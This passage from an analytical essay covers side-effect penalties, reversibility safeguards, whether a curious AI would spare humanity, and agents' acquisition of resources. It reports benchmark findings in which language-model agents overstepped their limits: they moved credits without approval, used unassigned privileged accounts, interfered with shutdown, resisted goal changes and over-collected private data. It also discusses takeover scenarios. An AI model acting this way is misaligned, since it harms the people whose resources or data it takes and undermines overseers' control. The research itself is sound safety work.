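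Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to parents, who try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic by accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. The station could similarly make some of its mistakes recoverable, for example by testing the gates in a scale model first, though this helps only with dangers the model reproduces.

### Penalties for side effects

When an agent has no mentor, its designer can reduce its reward for making large or irreversible changes. The designer then doesn't have to list every possible accident in advance, but does have to decide how to measure change.

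Relative reachability measures which states the agent can still get to. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists it among earlier ways of controlling side effects. One version of the penalty is

(1/N) Σ_y max{R(s₀, y) − R(s, y), 0}

where s is the state after the action, s₀ is the state if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all N states y. R(s, y) is 1 if the agent is already in y, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it would take time. Suppose there are four states, two with the silt intact and two without it, and travelling between states takes almost no time. Clearing the mill makes two of the four unreachable, so the penalty is about 0.5. Moving a chair makes none unreachable and has almost no penalty.

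Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed, measures what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the method allows for the possibility that the designer has specified the main reward R wrongly. The designer adds a list of auxiliary rewards, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on the i-th of these after taking action a in state s. If a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, then

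penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The scale can be the total of what the agent could achieve after the baseline action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count the same as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. It also means the method can discourage acquiring resources as well as destroying things. Extra computers would help the agent with many auxiliary goals, so acquiring them could carry a large penalty even if it harmed nothing.

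Suppose the station has auxiliary rewards for studying the silt, running calculations and housing visitors. It can clear the silt out of the mill and put new computers there, or buy a smaller building for the computers.

| Action | Main reward | Study the silt | Run calculations | House visitors | Penalty | Penalty counting losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
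| Clear the mill for computers | 8 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Put computers in a new building | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The scale is 30. If λ is below 9, the agent clears the mill, because the penalty is too weak to offset the extra reward. If λ is between 9 and 10, it chooses the new building. Above 10, it does nothing, even though the new building would destroy nothing. If the penalty counted only losses, the agent would choose the new building at any λ above 9, but nothing would limit how many computers it acquired.

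The method may also discourage learning. If an agent uses its own beliefs to calculate what it could achieve, a good survey of the river raises that estimate for any auxiliary goal that depends on the river. The survey would then carry a penalty like the one for computers. A designer might accept this in a machine that people don't yet trust, but it would make a flood forecaster less effective.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that such methods protect the agent's own options, while the people its actions affect may need something else. In the station example, if the designer left the silt off the list of auxiliary rewards, clearing the mill and using the new building would both have a penalty of 15. The mill has the higher main reward, so the agent would never choose the new building over it, whatever the value of λ. The penalty would not protect a historian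 who wanted to study the silt, because the agent's own measured abilities would be the same either way.

The paper also criticises adding protection to the reward, because the agent can then trade it against other things. At λ = 10, the agent leaves the silt alone when clearing the mill is worth 8 points, but would clear it for 20. The paper instead limits harm to other people first and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within those limits. It contrasts this with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a fixed allowance for lost performance. The paper also identifies conditions under which a penalty is enough.

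A strict limit has the opposite weakness. If it forbade any loss of silt, the agent couldn't take even one core to find out whether the rest was worth keeping. If it allowed small losses, the designer would still have to decide how small, which requires some estimate of what the silt is worth.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

Language-model agents act through tool calls, such as commands to edit a file, send a message or make a payment. It would be hard to calculate reachability for every state of the computers and people such an agent might affect. *Can You Undo It?* proposes a simpler safeguard, a shared format for declaring whether and how each kind of tool call can be reversed.

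The proposal treats disclosure separately, since information can't be recalled once somebody has read it. At the station, a program could restore a deleted forecast from a backup, but it couldn't take back a false flood warning after people had left their homes. It could send a correction, which would compensate for some of the harm.

Such declarations also depend on how people have set up the system. For example, a deleted file can be recovered only if it was backed up successfully. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world, and may lead it to repeat a payment it no longer has a record of. *Can You Undo It?* describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit such repetition.

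Another system, POLAR, searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed tool call and rejects the call if it doesn't appear reversible enough. *Can You Undo It?* suggests that designers could combine this check with the paper's own declarations, but it doesn't test the combination or claim to do better than POLAR.

A rule that blocks every irreversible action would block many useful ones. The station can't recall a flood warning, whether true or false, but it still has to send the true ones. For such actions, the agent still has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting. Labeling an action irreversible can only help the agent recognize when to make that comparison more carefully.

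## Whether an agent that values knowledge would preserve what it studies

The station keeps its old gauge readings because they might improve a flood warning. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake wouldn't need that reason to keep them, and some people hope that it would therefore take care of whatever it studies, including humanity. That depends on what the agent wants, because several different goals could count as valuing knowledge.

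### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It resembles AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, but doesn't need anyone to reward it. Aslanides and colleagues note that implementations of the two agents differ only in their utility functions.

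Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an agent that values knowledge. The agent starts with a list of programs that could be producing its observations and gives each a probability. After each observation, it rules out the programs that predicted something else. It aims to leave as little probability as possible on the programs that remain. If 1,024 programs were equally likely, it would prefer an experiment that left 4 of them to one that left 512.

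This works in environments where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau admitted that in other environments his agent could mistake noise for information and watch television static forever.

The trouble is that this agent seeks entropy. It chooses the actions whose results it finds hardest to predict, whether or not they would teach it anything. An information-seeking agent instead maximises its expected information gain. Suppose it gives each possible environment ν a probability w(ν), which becomes w(ν | h) after it has seen h. Its information gain is

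IG(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) log₂ [w(ν | h) / w(ν)].

This is the KL divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones. The agent doesn't know beforehand what it will see, so it takes the average:

E[IG] = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_h P_ν(h) log₂ [P_ν(h) / P_ξ(h)]

where P_ν(h) is the probability of seeing h in environment ν, and P_ξ(h) is the agent's overall prediction, the average of P_ν(h) over all the environments it considers possible. An experiment has a high expected gain when the possible environments disagree about how it will turn out. If they all predict the same thing, the gain is zero, even if what they all predict is a random result.

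The boat trip from the start of the report shows the difference. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the channel has moved, and its sonar is right 80% of the time. The information gain is 0.32 bits if the sonar reports a move and 0.12 if it reports no move. Leike defines the gain as the fall in entropy, which would be −0.28 bits in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The average gain is 0.18 bits under both definitions. But the sonar's report has an entropy of 0.90 bits, most of which comes from the sonar's errors. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and an information gain of 0. The entropy-seeking agent would therefore choose the coin toss, while the information-seeking agent would send out the boat.

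*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) tested both kinds of agent in a simulated grid with a source of noise. The entropy-seeking agents fixated on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

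Leike and Hutter (2015) point out another advantage in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The information-seeking agent eventually learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. At the station, for instance, it would find out what the never-opened east gate does.

Orseau and his co-authors show that the agent also avoids traps it could never leave. For this agent, a trap is a place where it would see the same thing whatever it did. A valley flooded by a broken embankment isn't a trap, because the agent could keep studying the flood.

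### Why it is hard to fool such an agent

Ring and Orseau asked what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward would set the box to show the highest possible reward. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would start using the box by the time it was more than two-thirds sure that the box existed. An agent that seeks correct predictions would set the box to show something predictable, and would then no longer observe the world.

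The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows what it would tell the box to show. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake this way, though he wasn't certain. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to being a general artificial intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. That makes it safe only if the designers' intentions are safe.

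### A limit on how much there is to learn

If the station sends out the boat once, it expects to gain 0.18 bits about the channel. A second trip with independent errors would add about 0.13 bits. Each later trip would add less, and the expected total from all trips could not exceed 0.72 bits, the entropy of the station's belief before the first trip.

This holds for everything a Bayesian agent learns. Each observation's expected gain is the entropy before it minus the expected entropy after it. When the agent adds up these differences over T observations, everything in between cancels out:

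total expected gain = H(w₀) − E[H(w_T)] ≤ H(w₀)

where w₀ is the agent's prior, w_T is its belief after T observations, and H is entropy. The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. An agent whose prior has finite entropy therefore has only a finite amount to learn, even if it lives forever.

The prior may have infinite entropy, since the agent might consider infinitely many environments possible. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by giving each environment the prior probability

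w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)(1 + ε)) / N

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, ε is a small positive number, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. If ε were zero, complicated environments would have so much weight between them that the entropy would be infinite. With ε = 0.1, an environment that needs a 100-bit program loses a further factor of about 1,000 relative to one that needs almost no program. That is enough to make the entropy finite.

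The limit applies to information, and an agent can go on being surprised after it has nothing left to learn. If it knows that a coin is fair, it can't predict the next toss, but it learns nothing from the toss. The same could happen with people if the agent regarded their individual choices as chance. Once it knew how often people marry or move house, it would learn nothing from the next wedding. If it thought that every choice had particular causes it could discover, it would have far more to learn from the same people. So how long it could keep learning from humanity would depend partly on what it regarded as chance.

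### Three goals that people call curiosity

A curious agent might want to gain information, to hold knowledge, or to have a complex world to observe. These goals can seem similar while the agent still knows little. But suppose it has scanned the paper archive in the station's spare room and can now predict every page, and the room could be used for more computers.

An agent that values gaining information has nothing more to learn from the pages. It would pulp them if the computers would help it learn something elsewhere, unless it suspected the paper contained something it hadn't thought to look for. It would protect any of its own records that helped it plan new experiments.

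Whether the agent preserves its knowledge also depends on how its designer counts information. If the agent compares future discoveries with what it knows today, it gains nothing by forgetting a file and reading it again. But if it adds up each surprise as it happens, it could erase its knowledge of a file worth 8 bits, reread the file to gain another 8 bits, and repeat this forever. The limit on total gain wouldn't apply, because forgetting raises the agent's entropy again.

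An agent that values holding knowledge would protect its scan of the archive and keep several copies. It might also keep the paper, so that it could check for damaged copies. It would have good reason to take these precautions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, observe that theorists usually give their agents a perfect memory, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the world and can be changed by it.

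But if this agent wanted to know everything about the present state of the world, it could also reach its goal by making the world simpler. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander (2023) imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system, because it could be sure it knew every fact about an empty one.

An agent that values a complex world might keep the archive even after it could predict every page, because the pages would be as complex as before. But it would replace the archive if it found something more complex. That could be random numbers, which by some standard measures are more complex than any archive.

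| Final goal | An archive it can predict | Its own records | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining information | Pulps it if the room is useful | Keeps those that help it plan experiments | Wants it until little is left to learn |
| Holding knowledge | Keeps secure copies, and perhaps the paper | Guards them for their own sake | Wants it for storage, backups and searching |
| A complex world to observe | Keeps it unless something more complex could replace it | Has little need of them | Wants it to create or watch complex things |

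All three agents, like agents with most other goals, have some use for more computers. Only the third has a lasting reason to preserve what it studies, and even it might prefer a substitute.

### The argument that a curious AI would spare humanity

Several people have argued that an AI much more capable than humans would preserve them because of what it could learn. The argument needs four premises:

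- The AI values knowledge.
- Humans are a rich source of knowledge.
- No copy, sample or simulation could replace them.
- Preserving them costs the AI less than it gains from them.

In July 2023, when his company xAI was new, Elon Musk said he wanted a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. Alexander quotes him as saying that such an AI would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He called it the best thing he could come up with for AI safety. Alexander acknowledged that it might be a first draft and expected things at the company to change.

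Musk said little about why an AI couldn't study a copy. The LessWrong post *AI Needs Us?* tries to explain why, using information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the post suggests that the shortest program for a human life may be as long as the life itself. It adds that human society may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to let it run.

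The post also appeals to chaos. Predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision would require accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. Predicting the 56th would require accounting for every particle in the universe. The post concludes that if an AI can't calculate what people will do, it must preserve them to find out.

A third version relies on what the AI might learn later. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) presents a letter to future AIs, developed from one that James Miller and others wrote in 2023. The letter argues that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it now knows, and might then discover a reason to want humans. If humans were gone by then, it might be able to recreate them, but this would take a lot of resources, and they would trust it less. Humans might also be useful data if the AI ever met another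 biological civilisation.

Chakrabarti's version applies the option-value argument for keeping the archive to people. It doesn't require a curious AI, because an AI with almost any goal could have a reason to wait if it thought humans might turn out to be useful. But that reason lasts only while the AI expects to learn something that could change its decision. The letter accepts something like this limit, since it asks only for a deferral, perhaps of hundreds of years.

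### Would the AI value knowledge for its own sake?

The page *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares curiosity with the determination of human chess players. Chess programs win without feeling determined, and a superintelligence could probably investigate the world and test hypotheses without finding anything fascinating. It would then value knowledge only as a means to its other goals, and would study humans only as long as the results might affect its decisions.

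Musk could answer that designers should make the AI curious on purpose. Alexander doubts that they could, because reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. He imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test of curiosity, but might still care only about things that already exist. It could then forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

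Some people on LessWrong reply that curiosity is easier to specify than morality because designers can measure it. An AI could earn reward for taking actions whose results it can't confidently predict, or for gaining information in the exact sense above. That is a fair point about specifying the goal, but it doesn't solve Alexander's problem of making sure that training produces that goal.

Curiosity defined as information gain is easy to specify, but it also gives people no special importance. Human curiosity is selective. A child who loves dinosaurs may be bored by history, and most adults would rather hear about their neighbours than about the electrons in a carbon atom. To make an AI curious about what people find interesting, designers would have to specify human preferences among truths, and that may be about as hard as specifying human values in general.

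### Are humans interesting enough?

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even an AI that valued fascinating things would probably find better uses for the matter and energy that humans need. It might build other minds to study, and for almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible minds wouldn't be human. Alexander suspects that after studying humans for a thousand years, an AI would start to find intelligent lizard-people an attractive alternative.

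A comment on *AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI that can create new things can design them to be interesting, and that they will usually serve that purpose better than anything that merely happens to exist. Nobody designed humanity to be interesting, so such an AI would see humans as relics, like rocks.

Orseau's remarks about faking knowledge suggest a reply. An agent can't gain information by putting something into the world that it already knows. If it designs a race of lizard-people, it already knows the design. Humans carry traces of billions of years of evolution and thousands of years of history that the agent didn't choose, so an information-seeking agent has some reason to prefer humans to lizard-people. The reply is strongest for an ideal agent that foresees all the consequences of its designs. A real AI would have to run its lizard-people to find out what they did, and could learn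 a lot from them.

Another commenter objects that, by the same argument, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible should turn everything, including people, into computers for calculating pi, since the only way to learn more digits is to compute them. The post's author replies that a superintelligent AI must value learning about increasingly complex things, and would prefer people to pi. People are more complex than pi in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can produce all of pi's digits. But television static is more complex than any human conversation by the same measure, so an AI that followed it might prefer watching static to learning about people.

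The argument can hold even if humans aren't the most interesting thing in the universe. The AI would only need to learn more from them than it could by using their resources for something else. That comparison depends on how much it has already learned. Suppose it gains 100 points of knowledge from studying humanity in the first year and 5% less every year after that, while the same resources would bring it 1 point a year elsewhere. It would stop studying humanity after about 90 years. Humanity might last much longer if people kept creating new things that the AI counted as information rather than noise.

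### Would scans, simulations or a few specimens be enough?

Alexander thinks an efficient AI might dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles and run simulations. It might eventually scan everyone and then no longer need living people.

How many people the agent would need depends on what it wants to know. Suppose it wants to know what share of people have some trait, and initially considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. Studying 1,000 people at random would give it about 4.4 bits of information about the share. Studying the other 8 billion, 8 million times as many people, would add only about 11.5 bits.

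A small sample is likely to miss very rare traits. An AI that sampled 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one person with a trait that occurs once in 1,000 people. For a trait that occurs once in 100 million, the chance would be only 0.003%, though about 80 living people would have it. *AI Needs Us?* makes this point when it replies that complex systems often depend on rare events and outliers. Chakrabarti similarly argues that a few people among billions produce ideas far outside the usual range.

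The AI might also want to know about every individual, not just the general pattern. Then a yes-or-no trait could provide up to 8 billion bits, one for each person, and no sample would be enough. But the AI would need to check each fixed fact only once, so it could scan everyone and get all 8 billion bits without keeping anyone alive afterward.

*AI Needs Us?* would answer that a scan is only a map of a person. Because of chaos, a simulation would soon diverge from what the real people would have done, but it could still be informative. Weather models can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they can show how wet a typical year is. Similarly, an AI interested in how societies work could learn from a simulated society that diverged from the real one. Only an AI that wanted to know what these particular people would do next, rather than regarding such details as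 noise, would have to keep them.

Two commenters say that the AI would need real humans to calibrate or verify its simulations. This seems right, but one of them adds that the AI would no longer need the humans once calibration succeeded. How soon that happened would depend on how accurate the simulations had to be. If a society keeps changing, a simulation that was accurate last century may need checking again.

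Alexey Turchin, whose 2021 message to future AIs is one of Chakrabarti's sources, gives what may be the best reply. Scanning brains would use a lot of a very young AI's resources, so it might have to preserve people until it was more advanced. By then it would have so much matter that it would gain little from the matter in their bodies.

A numerical example shows what this reply depends on. Suppose the AI values what it can learn from living people at 30 points, and a scan would preserve 27 of them. Early on, scanning subtracts 20 points, and the resources people use are worth 10 points to the AI. It would get 17 points by scanning people and then taking their resources (27 − 20 + 10), 10 by taking the resources without scanning, and 30 by leaving people alone, so it leaves them alone.

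Later, the deduction for scanning is only 1 point. If people's resources are worth 2, scanning people and taking their resources gives the AI 28 points, and it still leaves them alone. If their resources are still worth 10, it gets 36 points and no longer leaves them alone. Turchin's reply therefore works only if the value of human resources falls fast enough as the deduction for scanning shrinks. A critic also points out that the AI might not need detailed scans at first, because it could preserve brains by freezing or chemical fixation and study them later.

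People on LessWrong have noticed an even earlier danger. An AI might not realise that humans were interesting until it had already destroyed them.

### Would preserving humans cost less than it gains?

Chakrabarti argues in a letter that preserving humanity would take few resources. Life on Earth converts only a small part of the sunlight that reaches it into useful work, and an AI that had expanded into space would have far more energy than people need.

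Critics reply that the AI should consider how much value it would give up by leaving humans the matter they use, not what fraction of its resources that matter represents. If the AI could do more with each kilogram of matter as it advanced, the matter humans use would become more valuable to it, even if it had billions of times as much elsewhere. Turchin answers that extra matter is unlikely to keep bringing discoveries that change the AI's fate, so exploring 100 billion stars would not bring 100 billion such discoveries.

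The two sides disagree about how quickly further resources lose value. The flood station eventually stopped buying storage, but an AI whose utility grew in proportion to its computers would never stop acquiring more. It would take the resources people use unless people gave it at least as much in return. A curious AI with only a finite amount to learn should eventually lose interest in more computers, but also in people, for the same reason.

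The AI also might not preserve the world people live in, even if doing so took few of its resources. Turchin suggests a space station with an apartment for everyone, which might need 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about a billionth of Earth's volume. If the AI had a use for the rest of the planet, the station would let it keep its source of knowledge while setting aside less material.

He also counts benefits that have nothing to do with knowledge. He estimates a 10% chance that an AI is in a simulation that tests its behaviour, and a 10% chance that it will meet aliens who care how it behaved. In each case, he gives a 10% chance that sparing humans would make a difference. Sparing them would then reduce the risk to the AI's own survival by about 2 percentage points. The estimates are guesses, but a reduction of that size could matter more to an AI than anything it expected to learn.

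### Survival is not welfare

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the AI would keep humans as a source of knowledge. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm as a result. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might keep people in tanks. Alexander also notes that scientists have built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen and, once they found out, went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

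An information-seeking agent would have a reason to experiment. Suppose it has two equally likely theories about why people in a certain town cooperate, and both predict the same behaviour as long as nobody interferes. Watching the town, for however long, would not help it tell which theory is right. If the theories disagree about what people would do in a famine, causing a famine could give the agent up to 1 bit of information, and its goal includes no penalty for the suffering.

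*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the result could be equally bad if the AI cared about humans only as historical relics. The AI might preserve human brains, or record the arrangement of their atoms in a file. It might later sell a copy to aliens, who would run digital humans for their own purposes.

*AI Needs Us?* raises a moral objection to replacing people with simulations. A simulation accurate enough to be useful might contain conscious beings, and switching it off would kill them. The post takes the idea from the novelist Iain M. Banks. But an AI motivated only by curiosity would have no reason to care about this objection. At most, it might leave the simulation running to avoid losing data, and the beings inside could still be miserable.

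The best argument that a curious AI would preserve human society is that captive or frightened people are poor evidence of how people normally live. The AI might therefore leave some of society alone, just as researchers try not to disturb the wild animals they study. But this would protect only as many people as the AI needed to observe undisturbed. It would also give the AI a reason not to help them, since curing their diseases would change the society it wanted to observe.

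Alexander instead proposes building an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI built to be curious might have no reason to obey that second order.

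## Whether resource acquisition by learning systems is dangerous

An agent can harm people by gathering resources even if it has no interest in people. The flood station harms nobody by buying drives that nobody else wants, but if it takes over a hospital's computers for the same reason, to improve a forecast, patients might suffer. The fact that a system would benefit from more resources is therefore not enough to show that it is dangerous.

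### From useful resources to harm

The full argument has five premises:

- The system would achieve its goal better with more resources.
- It recognises a way to get them and is able to use it.
- Its goal leaves out some of the costs to other people.
- Other people need what it takes.
- Nobody stops it in time.

More resources help with many goals, but usually only up to a point, as with the station's drives. A program that books flights has little use for a data centre. The theorems about power don't show how much a particular system would try to acquire.

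A system needs more than intelligence to take resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards as factors in how autonomous AI could threaten humanity. According to the paper, a system may or may not seek resources, depending on its design and constraints. A forecasting program without a network connection can't rent a server, however useful the server would be.

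Many agents at work do have such access. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) explains that companies grant permissions by role and rarely change them, but assign new tasks every hour. An agent therefore usually has much broader permissions than its current task requires.

The premise about goals is the most disputed. Thorstad distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what it will pursue, and points out that an agent could pursue power without going far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that trained systems will sometimes have the wrong goals. In one case he cites, an agent learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. In new surroundings, it kept cutting as fast as it could and caused deforestation.

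But Thorstad denies that such cases show that AI would take everything. A system would do that only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued something else enough to outweigh it. He thinks language models understand people too well to make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o, now an old model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

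A model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish. In one of the tests below, most of the agents that took a shortcut had first opened a document that stated the limits. Smaller harms also require much less than Thorstad has in mind. The system's goal only has to leave out some of the harm its acquisitions do to other people.

Whether an agent deprives other people by acquiring a resource depends on the resource. If it fills a terabyte of storage, no one else can use that space. But it can read a file without taking it away from the owner, though the owner may lose privacy.

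On whether anyone would stop the system, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They admit that nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, and that a widening gap wouldn't prove that today's controls are inadequate. They also want separate evidence for each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe, including how the harm spreads, why people fail to intervene and why they can't recover. If an agent overspends a budget, that is good evidence of a small harm, but it supports only an early step in an argument about extinction.

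### Why diminishing returns don't prevent the harm

It might seem that an agent will do little harm if each further unit of a resource is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose, as in the earlier storage example, that the best use of S terabytes is worth about 13.4√S points. One more terabyte then adds 6.7/√S points, which falls as S grows. If a terabyte costs everyone together 0.67 points, the station should acquire storage until

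6.7/√S = 0.67,

which happens at 100 terabytes.

Now suppose only half of that loss falls on the agent. The other half falls on the town's offices, which share the drives and have less room for their own records. The agent takes storage until 6.7/√S falls to 0.335, which happens at 400 terabytes.

| Storage (TB) | Value of its best use | Full cost | Net gain to the agent | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
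| 100 | 134 | 67 | 100.5 | 67 |
| 200 | 189.5 | 134 | 122.5 | 55.5 |
| 400 | 268 | 268 | 134 | 0 |
| 800 | 379 | 536 | 111 | −157 |

The agent stops on its own at 400 terabytes because it would be worse off with 800, but it stops too late. When it goes from 100 to 400, it gains 33.5 points while the offices lose 100.5, and the storage no longer brings any net benefit.

If the agent bears a fraction f of the cost, it takes 100/f² terabytes. When it bears one tenth of the cost, it takes 10,000 terabytes, which causes a net loss to everyone of 5,360 points. The amount it takes is therefore very sensitive to its share of the cost, even though each additional terabyte adds less to its utility.

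Economists call the part of the cost that falls on others an externality, and a company that pollutes a river has the same incentive as this agent. If the offices had no use for the drives and lost nothing, the full cost would be 0.335 and 400 terabytes would be the right amount. An outsider who saw only how much storage the agent had bought couldn't tell whether the offices had lost anything.

### Tests of whether agents take resources

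Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten language models as agents working at a computer terminal. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team was about to run out of cloud credits. The agent could scale down the team's services or request an extension, but it could also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to submit a job to a cluster of GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) before a deadline, and could do so through a higher-privilege account it hadn't been assigned. Other tasks let the agent interfere with a shutdown.

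Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the files and accounts afterwards, so the score didn't depend on what the agents reported. After two manual corrections, 86 runs (5.1%) included a shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. Of the 86 runs, 73 were on the credit transfer and two other tasks, and the other 13 were on the GPU task and the remaining three.

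Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not succeed. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, but telling the agent that success was critical had no effect.

The rules allowed the shortcut in two conditions. The reported differences imply that those conditions account for about 18 of the 86 cases, so agents broke a rule in fewer than 5.1% of runs. Agents used a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless for the task, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful.

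An agent running on GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after scaling down the team's services. It moved the missing credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. The GLM-5.1 agent broke a rule to acquire resources, but it took only as much as the task needed.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had other language models audit the 86 cases, and the audit confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits. The audit can't show whether the agents understood what they had opened. The tasks were also short and involved no real people, and some agents may have recognised that they were being tested without saying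 so.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models control of a Linux computer and assigned them a series of routine jobs, such as creating a user account. They counted an action as power-seeking if it went beyond what the job required, for example, if the model also gave itself full administrator rights. In some conditions, they warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

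Language models judged the logs. They tended to flag too much, so Azarm and colleagues used human ratings to correct the results. Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. These rates cover self-preservation and concealment as well as resources, so the rate for resources alone may be lower. When Azarm and colleagues told models outright to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judges missing obvious cases. Models more often resisted changes to their goals or exploited flaws in how a task was specified.

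Earlier tests are less useful here. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested knowledge seeking, but it measured models' ability to do it rather than their tendency to. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify it as a test that mixes ability and tendency, and they consider its focus narrow.

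### Information and access beyond the task

Agents seem to go beyond their task more often when they are taking information. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent could finish within its limits but that also gave it a tempting way to exceed them. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email had the contact record it needed, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

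The experiment covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks exceeded their limits in 43–61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 collected too much data on 54% of tasks, compared with 16–20% for each other kind of overreach, such as using a forbidden tool. Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its limits in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks, so its low rate is little evidence of restraint.

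These figures don't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and they accepted a task automatically only if agents overreached in at least two of eight trial runs. Some of the limits came from professional norms that an agent had to infer. When people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%. Still, on 86% of the tasks analysed, an agent succeeded without overreaching in at least one run, so the agents usually had an alternative.

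*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. It tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning and with three kinds of supporting software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when something malicious in their surroundings directed or misled them (17.6%).

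Most conditions in *Instrumental Choices* stated a rule and left an official procedure available, while the other two benchmarks focused on situations where agents were known or expected to overstep. The lower rate in *Instrumental Choices* therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents are more careful with money than with data.

*OverAct* (2026) tested seven models in eight areas involving private information and found that they often retrieved more than a request required, much more so when the request was vague. The excess also grew with the number of available tools, though less than proportionally. *FORTIS* (2026) found a similar tendency in how agents choose tools. When a request covered several items, agents picked a tool that could act on many items at once instead of using a narrower tool several times.

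We should expect much of this, given the value of information. If an agent can search a mailbox with no downside to itself, it has a reason to do so whenever something there might improve the email. In terms of the storage example, the mailbox's owner bears the whole cost, so the agent stops only when it expects to find nothing else useful.

### Drives, habits, misreadings and errors

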